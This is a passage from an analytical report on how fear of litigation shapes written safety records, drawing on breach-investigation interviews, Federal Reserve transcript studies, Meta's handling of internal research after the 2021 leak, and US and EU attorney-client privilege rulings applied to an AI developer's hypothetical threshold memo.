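The interviews show that some lawyers discourage reports, and that the practice is ordinary enough for them to describe it to strangers. They can't show how common it is, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. If half of 23 lawyers discourage reports, it doesn't follow that half of all breaches go without one, because an interview study counts each lawyer equally, however many breaches their firm handles. Some law firms, known in the trade as "breach mills", handle thousands of incidents a year at low rates, while an expensive firm may take on only a few for its regular clients.

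The choice of interviewees also matters. The researchers approached well-known specialists whose work involves confidentiality, and then others whom those specialists recommended. They didn't interview companies' own general counsels, who might have described a different balance. Measuring how common the practice is would require a random sample of breaches and a check of which ones led to a written report.

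The study's findings on security assessments are the most relevant to an AI developer, though the evidence is mixed. A memo about raising a threshold resembles a security assessment more than a breach report, because it is written before anything has gone wrong. Most of the people interviewed thought that the risk of disclosure did little to stop companies commissioning assessments, because finding a weakness early is so valuable. But some lawyers toned the assessments down by removing dramatic language and unrealistic deadlines, and objected to pages covered in red warnings. One had recently told investigators to leave a terrible assessment in draft.

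If AI companies behave similarly, they will probably still write threshold memos, but in blander language than the writers would have chosen. The investigators in the study mostly wanted to write more than the lawyers allowed, so timid wording in a document may come from the lawyers rather than the writer.

### The committee that learned it was on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff prepare the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the committee to be more open, most of them learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, five years after each meeting. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publication would replace real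 debate with "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

This is a very good test because many of the same people held the same kind of meeting before and after the discovery, and the older transcripts record what they said when they thought nobody outside would ever read it.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared meetings before and after the change, 72 in all. They studied disagreement in the discussion because members rarely vote against the chairman. After 1993, members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. That fits his warning, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a different economy or new appointments.

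In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used software to sort the transcripts by topic and count words, questions and numbers. They focused on the four years before and after the change, and on the 19 members serving when it happened. When these members discussed interest rates, each used about 30 percent more words and 45 percent more numbers than before, but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. Members seem to have begun reading prepared remarks instead of arguing.

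These averages have the same weakness as the earlier comparison. Staff also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which might have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans. Newcomers have less established reputations, so they should care more about what outsiders will think. They changed more than veterans did in the same meetings. Neither a recession nor the editing can easily explain that difference, because both would affect the whole committee.

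The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Percentages are relative to the average before 1993.

| | Discussing the economy | Discussing interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

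The researchers see two effects, discipline and conformity. Discipline means that people prepare better when they know others will judge their work. Newcomers brought more data, and they raised a wider range of topics in the discussion of the economy, for which everyone prepares beforehand. Conformity means that people avoid remarks that would make them stand out. In the discussion of interest rates, which Greenspan opened with his own proposal, newcomers kept to a narrower range of topics and took less part in the back-and-forth.

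The evidence about dissent is weaker. The 3.5 percent figure comes from a statistical prediction based on the topics each member raised. When Hansen and colleagues instead used the earlier study's direct record of dissent, newcomers still seemed to dissent less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The drop in questions is larger and may matter more for a safety team, because a member who asks a colleague to explain a number may expose a mistake without dissenting.

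The committee does not appear to have been worse off overall. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, measured by how likely colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, were to take up their topics later. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, used data from 1970 to 2008 to try to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They also found less dissent after the change, but better recommendations on the whole. Openness helped in recessions and did some harm in booms. Their main explanation is that members who wanted to look competent and impartial suppressed their own policy biases. Their conclusions depend heavily on a model that treats every meeting as taking place in either a boom or a recession and assumes that some members always know which it is.

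Members may also have moved their real arguments into private conversations before the meeting. Transparency rules discouraged the whole committee from meeting informally, but Greenspan did talk to governors one at a time. Hansen and colleagues checked for this by looking only at the regional bank presidents, who work outside Washington and had fewer chances for such talks. The effects were stronger among them, which makes private conversations a less likely explanation for the results, though some arguments may still have moved elsewhere.

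The Federal Reserve's experience doesn't show that exposure will improve an AI company's memos. The committee's meetings were taped, so its members couldn't avoid making a record and could only prepare. A safety team can leave the memo unwritten or settle the matter in a phone call, as the breach investigators did.

What people put on record also depends on who they expect to read it. A central banker who cites plenty of figures looks well informed when the transcript comes out. Committee members faced no lawsuit over what they said, and they knew that five years would pass before anyone read it. An engineer who writes "3 percent" may be thinking of a plaintiff's lawyer reading it, and Viscusi's experiments give her some reason to worry.

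### The nincompoop and the civil servants

People in Britain have long argued about the same question. The country's Freedom of Information Act, which took full effect in 2005, lets anyone ask a public body for documents. In his 2010 memoir, Tony Blair, whose government passed the act, called himself a "nincompoop" for doing so, because he thought governments can't discuss hard decisions frankly if they expect their discussions to be published. Several former ministers and senior officials have agreed with him.

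Researchers who looked for the damage found much less of it. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London interviewed officials in central government and published the results in 2010. They heard of occasional cases of people writing less because of the Act, but found no general decline they could attribute to it. Officials gave other reasons for poor records, including email, lack of time and ministers who preferred to settle things in conversation. Some worried more about leaks than about information requests. Others thought having no record of a decision would be more embarrassing than releasing a frank one.

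A committee of MPs reviewed the Act in 2012. It heard strong warnings from former ministers and officials, but said it could not conclude with any certainty that the Act had made people less frank.

This evidence has the same weakness as the breach interviews, which here probably makes the effect look smaller. Advising against a written report is normal practice for a lawyer, but a civil servant who leaves something out of a file is breaking the rules of the job and may not admit it to a researcher. On the other hand, ministers who complain about disclosure have an interest in reducing it, and they seldom offer examples that anyone can check.

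The exposure under the Act is also mild. Officials can refuse to release policy advice if they can show that the public interest favors keeping it secret. A frank note that gets out may embarrass a minister, but it won't normally cost the department hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain's experience is therefore a good reason to distrust officials who predict disaster from any disclosure, but it is weaker evidence about a company that expects to face a jury.

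### Meta after the 2021 leak

On September 14, 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published findings from Facebook's own research, which an employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. Among teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32 percent said Instagram made them feel worse. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to his top executives that recent events had made him consider whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". The email became public in early 2026 in the New Mexico case against the company, now called Meta. Digitpatrox reprinted The Verge's report on the email as *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues after research got it in trouble*.

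Zuckerberg wrote that Apple, unlike his own company, "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". As he saw it, Apple left people responsible for what they did on its services, so it had never built up a staff to study the harms or a collection of studies that someone could leak. This had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube, Twitter and Snap took a similar approach to a lesser degree. Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, which he thought only made it look as if more abuse took place there.

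Zuckerberg's complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because if one company looks for harm and reports it while its competitors do not look, the public may conclude that the honest company is the dangerous one. But he was also explaining why his company might want to know less about harm to its users.

But Javier Olivan, then one of his vice presidents, thought the responsible thing was to continue the research, though perhaps only in areas where the use of Meta's products had a clear link to the problem. David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed with Olivan and said the work also made for better products. A few days later, Guy Rosen, who led the company's work on abuse of its platforms, listed several options with arguments for and against each. The mildest was to centralize the teams that studied sensitive subjects and control who could see their work, and the most drastic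 was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when the company needed a study.

The executives chose to centralize. They planned to announce this just after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress, until he objected that it would leak and make him look as if he had been hiding something. Meta made the announcement before he testified.

In *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, Hughes and Swift (2026) describe the email as asking whether Meta should stop studying harm to mental health. The email's wording, quoted above, is milder, and Meta did not stop the research. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and had used it to introduce accounts with built-in protections for teenagers. In October 2021, less than six weeks after the email, Zuckerberg told analysts that the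 company had an "open culture" that encouraged research and discussion (Fortune, 2021).

This email is better evidence of motive than an outsider can usually get. The chief executive described the pressure in his own words, one day after the event that caused it, to people who could act on it. The email was marked privileged and confidential in the subject line, so he was probably not writing for the public. At that point he feared bad press, and he did not mention a lawsuit in the reported passages.

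### What Meta's researchers say changed

Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath about the aftermath of the leak to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. They were among six current and former employees who had given Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. Sattizahn had worked at the company since 2018, so he could compare the years before and after the leak. According to Rev's *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*, he testified that lawyers or managers began to monitor every stage of research, and that the company closed off work groups so that he could no longer easily share safety findings with other teams.

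In written answers after the hearing, Jason Sattizahn said that lawyers had reviewed and edited nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. They also told him that some studies could not go ahead because having the knowledge would be risky for Meta (Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*). Blocking a study goes further than cautious wording, because even a candid memo can't report data the company never collected.

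Savage studied the safety of children using Meta's virtual-reality headsets. She said lawyers had rejected questions about the kinds of harm the children suffered, and had removed findings from reports or made them more abstract. Her research managers and the lawyer assigned to her said the new process would protect researchers if their work leaked, and the lawyers added that it would "mitigate risk" to Meta (Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*). According to an internal document she quoted, the company had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of conducting and sharing sensitive research.

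Meta disputes most of this. It said its lawyers give advice but never edit results, research leaders decide which studies to pursue, and the changes were meant to keep research accurate. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage replied that approving a study is not the same as carrying it out. The chief technology officer had approved Savage's proposal to find out headset users' real ages, with a budget of more than $1 million, but the company later canceled it. Meta said it did so because it was already building parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage said the parental tools were already out when the company approved her project.

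The researchers who came forward were the ones who objected most, and Meta fired Sattizahn after a dispute. Others may have found the lawyers less intrusive. But the testimony agrees with Meta's own documents on the order of events: a leak, a discussion of how to limit the damage from research, and then tighter control over the research. The parties disagree mainly about how far the lawyers went.

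### What is known about AI companies

The verdicts against Meta in March 2026 gave AI companies a new reason to avoid studying the harm their products may cause. If a company studies how its chatbot affects lonely or suicidal people, plaintiffs may use the research against it in court. Some developers will probably now do less of this research, or let their lawyers direct it.

If a developer canceled or narrowed a planned study after the verdicts, that would show a change, provided there was some evidence of the reason. No clear case seems to have become public. Outsiders can watch whether developers keep publishing figures like the one OpenAI gave in October 2025, when it estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If such figures stopped appearing, outsiders still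 wouldn't know whether the companies had stopped collecting them.

The signs of caution from before the verdicts concern publication. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for very capable AI, left in October 2024. He wrote that so many people now reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought important. In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI could harm the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company, told colleagues he saw a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for OpenAI. The company said it had expanded its economic research.

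Neither Brundage nor Cunningham said that he had left a reason out of an internal safety memo because a court might read it. Almost no current or former staff of AI companies have given direct testimony of this kind. That doesn't show that such omissions never happen, because someone who is careful about what she writes inside the company will probably also be careful about describing it in public, and confidentiality agreements may make her more careful.

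Court files don't provide the missing evidence, since they contain only what people did write. Brockman's journal shows that a senior executive could be very frank on paper in 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit and few people had thought of suing it. We would learn much more from knowing whether he kept the same kind of journal after 2023, when the lawsuits began.

The case for a chilling effect at AI companies is therefore an inference from other fields. The inference is fairly strong for documents written after an incident, when lawyers are already in charge. For a threshold memo written during routine work, the most likely effect is softer wording and fewer recorded objections, but the size of that effect is unknown.

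### Other reasons for a thin record

A thin record may have nothing to do with lawyers. The simplest alternative explanation is haste. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. People who have a week to test a model won't spend two days writing a careful account of their doubts. But haste should make all records thin, including flattering ones, and the breach lawyers were willing to pay for a report when the findings were favorable. That suggests a cause other than lack of time.

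Some reports may also be missing because of cost rather than caution. The law firms that handled the most breaches charged less and followed a standard procedure with little documentation, and perhaps nobody wanted to pay for the hours a report takes.

Competition also gives AI companies a reason to keep secrets. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, partly to protect its lead over competitors. A company worried about competitors will limit who can read a memo and may leave out how the model was trained. It has much less reason to leave out that an evaluator disagreed, or that the team was only guessing at a probability. If memos omit these but keep the technical details, competition is a poor explanation for the omissions.

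Internal politics is the hardest influence to separate from fear of a lawsuit, because both lead people to leave out the same sentences. An evaluator who thinks the tests were too weak has to write this about colleagues she will see the next morning, and perhaps about a manager who decides on her promotion. The newcomers at the Federal Reserve asked fewer questions without any threat of litigation, because people whose opinion mattered to them would one day read the transcript. In an AI company, such people may read the memo the same afternoon. Better legal protection wouldn't help the evaluator much if the reader she fears is her manager.

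## When does attorney-client privilege protect a safety rationale?

The evaluator's manager may well be worried about a jury seeing her threshold memo. He could tell her to send it to the legal department first and write "privileged" at the top. This wouldn't protect most of the memo, because the team wrote it to decide how dangerous a model is, not to get legal advice.

### Who is speaking, to whom and why

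*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026), a federal court decision in the authors' copyright suits against OpenAI, gives the usual test for privilege. A communication is privileged if it is between a client and a lawyer, they intend to keep it confidential and do so, and its purpose is to get or give legal advice.

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court considered which employees' communications with a corporation's lawyers are privileged. After accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials to win business, Upjohn's general counsel sent managers abroad a questionnaire about such payments and interviewed many of them. The tax authorities demanded the answers, and an appeals court held that privilege covered only senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court disagreed,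 because lower-level employees often have the facts that the lawyers need. A junior evaluator's message to a company lawyer can therefore be privileged. But the privilege belongs to the company, so its executives can later hand over her message without asking her.

*Upjohn* also shows that privilege doesn't protect facts. A manager could refuse to say what he had told the lawyers, but he had to say whether he had paid an official. If the families' lawyer asks the evaluator under oath whether she thought the testing was adequate, she has to answer, even if she told the general counsel what she thought.

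Most disputes are about purpose, because in-house lawyers also give business advice. Federal courts in New York and California generally ask whether the primary purpose of a communication was legal advice. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected an internal investigation under an easier test, because legal advice was one of its significant purposes. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about which test applies, then dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding the question. California's state courts look at the main purpose of the whole relationship between lawyer and client, which usually protects more, so a message can be privileged in state court there but not in federal court.

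Privilege depends on keeping the message confidential. Within the company, the message should go only to people who need the advice. Sending it to an outsider normally ends the privilege, unless the outsider is an expert whom the lawyer needs in order to understand the client's problem. That exception comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a case about an accountant who worked for a law firm. The court compared him to an interpreter, but it added that a client who wants only accounting gets no privilege by hiring the accountant through a lawyer.

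Work-product protection has a different test. Most federal courts ask whether the document was prepared "because of" current or expected litigation. A document doesn't qualify if the company would have written much the same thing anyway, even if its lawyers find it useful. In the leading case, *United States v. Adlman* (1998), the document was an analysis of the likely outcome of a tax dispute over a planned corporate restructuring. The appeals court said such an analysis could qualify even though it helped the company make a business decision.

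### The threshold memo, part by part

Suppose the memo also had a legal page. On it, the team asks the company's lawyer whether raising the threshold would contradict something the company has promised in public. The lawyer answers, and adds her view of how a lawsuit by an attacker's victims would go. A judge would probably sort the document like this:

| Part of the memo | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
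| The 3 percent estimate and its range | Not protected | The team would need it even if the company had no lawyers |
| The evaluator's dissent | Not protected | She disputes the quality of the tests, not the law |
| The competitor's date and the six-week delay | Not protected | It is a business consideration |
| The question about the public promise | Privileged | It asks for legal advice |
| The lawyer's answer | Privileged | It gives legal advice |
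| The lawyer's forecast of a lawsuit | Privileged, and perhaps also work product | The second protection depends on whether the company really expected a suit |

The company would then produce the memo with the legal page blacked out, and the families would get every worrying passage discussed in the last three sections.

Copying the lawyer on the whole memo changes very little, because the team still didn't write it to get her advice. Attaching it to a real request for advice doesn't help much either. The covering email may be privileged, but sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make that document privileged. Labeling the memo as privileged doesn't settle the matter. David Levine, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, said in Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) that labeling can be too broad and leaves the question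 to a judge.

Overusing the privilege label can lead a judge to check the claims. In September 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents after plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use when they log withheld documents (Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

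### Hiring the experts through a law firm

A more careful company might have its outside lawyers commission the analysis, as many companies do after a data breach. Even then, judges have often considered the report's purpose when deciding whether it is privileged.

Capital One already had a contract with the security company Mandiant when a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant, with essentially the same work and payment terms, except that Mandiant would report to the lawyers. The bank had classed its original payment to Mandiant as a business expense, not a legal one. It later gave the finished report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In May 2020, a magistrate judge ruled that the report wasn't protected as work product, because the bank would have commissioned a very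 similar one without any lawsuit. A district judge agreed a month later. The case led some breach lawyers to stop asking for reports.

The second case involved Clark Hill, a law firm. Hackers broke into its network in 2017 and published personal information about a client, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, who sued the firm. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, an ordinary one by its usual security company and a separate one by the consultancy Duff & Phelps, which its outside lawyers had hired to help them give legal advice. In January 2021, Judge James Boasberg found little sign of the ordinary investigation. The Duff & Phelps report was the only written account of what had happened, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. The report also contained pages of recommendations on improving security. Boasberg rejected both work-product protection and privilege because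 the firm had wanted security expertise rather than legal advice.

The retailer Target had done better in 2015. It had actually run two investigations of its data breach, an ordinary one and a separate one for its lawyers, and a judge protected most of what the lawyers' team produced. But Target could withhold those papers largely because the ordinary investigation had produced its own. A developer that copied Target would also have to write an ordinary safety memo, and the families would want that memo.

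The developer's own safety framework further weakens a work-product claim. If the framework requires a written analysis before any threshold changes, the company would have written the memo whether or not it expected a lawsuit. Writing these memos routinely helps the company get them admitted as business records, but it also makes them hard to withhold.

### OpenAI and the deleted books

In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022. The authors suing the company want to know why it deleted them. Their brief, *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), points out that OpenAI says it has never deleted any other training dataset. If staff deleted the books because they thought they had broken the law,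 that would help prove willful infringement.

In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025, Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer testifying on the company's behalf, said that lawyers had taken part in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel told him to answer no more questions about it. That June, the company tried to replace its earlier letters with versions that didn't mention non-use. By the end of July, it said it didn't believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

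The authors and a group of news publishers also wanted employees' messages. On October 1, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce most of the disputed emails and Slack messages because they weren't legal advice (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025). One of the disputed documents was a Slack channel called "excise-libgen". The only contribution from a lawyer was by Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who renamed the channel "project-clear". Wang ruled that a title isn't privileged unless it reveals legal advice by itself, and she cited an earlier case in which employees had merely copied a lawyer on their emails (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion*, 2025). The renaming probably hurt OpenAI more than it helped, since a jury may wonder why anyone wanted a blander name.

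Wang went much further on November 24. She thought it "strains credulity" that every reason for the deletion was privileged, because privilege doesn't protect facts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. She also held that OpenAI had waived any privilege. It had said it deleted the datasets because it wasn't using them, then tried to withdraw that reason, and its changing account had made its claims a "moving target". It had also put its good faith in dispute by denying that it infringed willfully. She ordered OpenAI to hand over its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about why it deleted the datasets, along with internal references to LibGen. OpenAI could keep the privilege only if it gave up its good-faith defense and any factual argument against willfulness (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again*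 (2025)).

OpenAI took its objections to Stein, the judge above her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that at a hearing in January 2026 he said it was "not a good look" that the company had wavered. But on February 6 he set her order aside. He reasoned that "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, so disclosing it couldn't waive privilege. Stein called OpenAI's later wording "inartful" and said its lawyers had wrongly stopped Trinh from answering a question about unprivileged facts, but he didn't think this was serious enough for the company to lose its privilege. On good faith, he distinguished a defendant that only denies acting willfully, which leaves the plaintiffs to prove willfulness, from one that says its people believed they were acting lawfully. The second defendant is asking the jury to consider what its people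 believed, so the other side may then see what the lawyers told them.

OpenAI avoided waiving privilege by giving up a defense. Its lawyers told Stein, "we are not presenting a good-faith defense." The company can still argue fair use and use facts to contest willfulness, but none of its employees can tell the jury that they thought the downloading was legal. OpenAI has also said it won't offer any non-privileged reason for the deletion, so the jury may learn that it deleted the books without learning why.

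For each work, a court can normally award between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For a hypothetical class of 100,000 works, a finding of willfulness would raise the maximum from $3 billion to $15 billion. Stein also mentioned that a defendant who proves good faith can reduce the award to $200 per work. Losing that defense probably matters little to OpenAI, because a copyright notice in a book usually defeats it. OpenAI's more serious loss is that it must argue against the $150,000 maximum without testimony about what its own people believed.

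Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its undisclosed reasons for deleting the pirated books are embarrassing or sensible. A cautious lawyer might have advised deleting the books after training, and another judge has since faulted Anthropic for keeping a permanent library of pirated books. If OpenAI's reason was that sensible, it is now withholding evidence as privileged that would have helped its case.

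An executive who testifies in a lawsuit over a safety decision that "I thought the risk was about 3 percent and that we could accept it" is describing a belief about the model, not about the law. Her testimony doesn't waive privilege over the lawyers' files, provided that her belief came from the safety team's memo. If the company had put all its safety reasoning into letters to and from its lawyers, she couldn't explain her belief without relying on those letters, which would put their privilege at risk.

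### Four documents from Meta

The authors had also argued that OpenAI's messages fell under the crime-fraud exception, the rule that privilege doesn't cover advice a client seeks or uses to further a crime or fraud. The exception doesn't apply when a client only tells a lawyer about a past fraud. Wang and Stein both refused to apply it, partly because the lawyers' messages came years after the downloading. In the litigation over social media and teenagers, judges have reached opposite conclusions about whether the exception covers the same four documents.

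The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that the company had misled consumers. Meta produced the four documents in discovery, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. They were written between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over harm to young users. Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private and describes them in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two, researchers pass on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. In the third, researchers discuss lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerns a presentation for executives about the harmful content teenagers saw. The verbs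 she quotes from the lawyers' advice include "remove", "block" and "limit".

Williams assumed the documents were privileged. She rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived the privilege by denying, in a 2021 interview, that it buries research it doesn't like. The denial didn't reveal any legal advice, and Meta wasn't using it to win a lawsuit. By that reasoning, a company can publicly say that it never suppresses research and still withhold lawyers' messages that might show the opposite.

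But in October 2025 Williams held that the crime-fraud exception applied. Under *In Re Public Defender Service* (Glickman, 2003), the exception in D.C. requires only probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and then misused the advice. Williams relied on older decisions that extend it to other serious misconduct, if that misconduct is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". She thought that changing research to hide liability during a lawsuit could qualify, but she didn't decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. A Meta spokesperson called the messages "routine, appropriate" discussions between lawyers and their client, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

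On January 5, 2026, Williams refused to reconsider. She said Meta couldn't use "sleight of hand" to describe the messages as something else (Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Within ten days, two California judges had reached the opposite conclusion.

In the federal litigation, the judge overseeing discovery agreed that advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, could lose its privilege, but he found that nobody had done either. In *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, Berman (2026) goes through the opinion (cited there under a June date) document by document. The first two documents concerned wording in the proposal for a study called MYST. According to one employee, the researchers "ultimately" left that wording unchanged. The third was about redesigning the same study. The fourth concerned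 slides that staff did change, but Meta confirmed that it still had the versions from before the lawyers' advice, and the judge ordered it to produce them. The plaintiffs could then compare the drafts and see every change without reading what the lawyers had said. The judge left open the possibility of revisiting the issue if the old versions turned out not to exist.

The state court in Los Angeles was more protective. It held that a lawyer's advice about what research to do next, how to describe it and whether to publish it is privileged, so long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Opponents may still tell a jury that the company changed or dropped a study, but they can't see the legal advice that may have led to it.

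Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an emergency order that overrules a trial judge before the case ends. The court refused on July 16, 2026. It said it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). That standard is so high that even a mistaken order could survive it. The court left Williams's order in place but didn't endorse her reasoning.

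### Routine advice or a cover-up?

Business groups saw the D.C. order as a threat to ordinary legal work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that Williams found only that the advice might "obfuscate" Meta's liability, not that anyone had destroyed evidence or asked a lawyer how to. But almost any good advice about legal risk makes a company harder to sue. For example, a lawyer who stops an engineer from presenting a guess as the company's conclusion makes the document more accurate, but also deprives an opponent of a useful quotation.

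Williams's second order treated the messages as evidence of the consumer fraud that the District alleged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice replied that a message can be evidence of a fraud without having helped anyone commit it, and that Williams hadn't connected these internal chats to any false statement to the public. If relevance were enough, a plaintiff could obtain a company's legal advice by putting the word "fraud" in the complaint. They also objected that she refused to look at sworn statements from the employees, which the federal judge in California did consider.

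Their broader argument is about how companies would respond. They quote *Upjohn*: "An uncertain privilege ... is little better than no privilege at all." A manager who can't be sure her question will stay private may not ask it, and may censor her staff more heavily than a lawyer would have advised. This is a serious concern for a safety team, because an engineer who suspects that a release would be illegal ought to be able to ask a lawyer about it bluntly.

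The District argued from the purpose of the privilege, which is to let clients speak freely so that lawyers have a chance to talk them out of wrongdoing. It said Meta's lawyers did the reverse by telling researchers to remove some of their findings, saying that investigators could use them, when Meta was already facing lawsuits about what it knew of harm to teenagers. This differs from correcting an overstatement, because the lawyers objected to the research as damaging rather than wrong. The District added that the same researchers had given testimony contradicting their own messages. If so, the privilege was protecting advice and also keeping a court from learning that testimony was unreliable. *DC judge correctly ruled Meta likely violated crime-fraud exemption, DC AG says* (Hughes, 2025) reports that the District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, told Williams in November 2025 that she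 had ruled correctly.

The Chamber has the stronger argument about "obfuscation", because the word is too vague for lawyers to know what they may not do. The California test is much clearer, but it depends on the old drafts. Meta hadn't produced those drafts before the plaintiffs fought over the chats, and it could find them only because its software had saved them. The test also doesn't help when a lawyer stops a study before it begins, because no earlier version of the data exists, and under the Los Angeles ruling the privilege clearly covers advice about future research. That gap matters more for safety than for litigation, because a plaintiff can still use a study's absence in an argument, but a safety team can't learn what the study would have shown.

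A third California judge, this one in federal court, has suggested a simpler approach that doesn't require anyone to prove a crime or a fraud. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers presided over a trial in August 2026 in which four states accused Meta of misleading the public about Instagram and Facebook. The states wanted to call Jason Sattizahn, the former Meta researcher who had told the Senate that lawyers controlled his work. Meta asked her to bar him from describing what its lawyers had said. According to the Daily Journal, she refused to impose a blanket ban and said she would look at each communication separately. In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is mainly giving business advice, which isn't privileged.

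The judge gave the example of a lawyer who tells a researcher, in a privileged message, to change report A, after which the company publishes a revised version, A1. The message may stay secret, but the researcher can still tell the jury what was in A. She protected one exhibit because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality had much to do with the case. Her comments don't bind other judges, but if others follow them, an AI company whose lawyers rewrite threshold memos should expect the lawyers' edits to become evidence too.

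### Less protection in Europe

In Europe, a developer's communications with its in-house lawyers aren't always privileged. In 2003, European Commission officials searched the British offices of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals company, in a competition investigation. They copied two emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. In 2010, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* that such emails aren't privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. The court reasoned that an in-house lawyer depends on her employer, so she can't be as independent as an outside lawyer, whatever her professional duties. An earlier ruling had already limited the privilege to lawyers qualified to practice in Europe, so it doesn't cover a developer's law firm in San Francisco.

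The rule covers competition cases run by the Commission, and it is unclear whether it would also apply when the Commission investigates a developer under the EU's AI Act. National courts have their own rules. English courts protect advice from in-house lawyers, but they define the client more narrowly than *Upjohn* does. Unless litigation is in prospect, the privilege covers only employees whose job includes seeking legal advice for the company. It may not cover an evaluator who answers a lawyer's questions about a failed test. A threshold memo usually concerns a model that the company sells in both America and Europe, so its author should assume the weaker protection.

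### What secrecy would cost a safety team

Even if a court accepted the whole threshold memo as privileged, the company would have to treat it as legal advice to keep it privileged. Only the executive and the few employees who needed the memo to act could read it. The team that takes over the threshold next year might have to ask the legal department why the number had changed. The engineers building the safeguards would probably get a lawyer's summary, and the breach investigators had found that such summaries often contain mistakes.

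Sending the memo to an outside evaluator would normally waive the privilege, unless the lawyers had hired her to help them give legal advice. But an evaluator who works for the company's lawyers isn't much of an independent check, and the Clark Hill ruling shows that a judge may still reject the claim of privilege.

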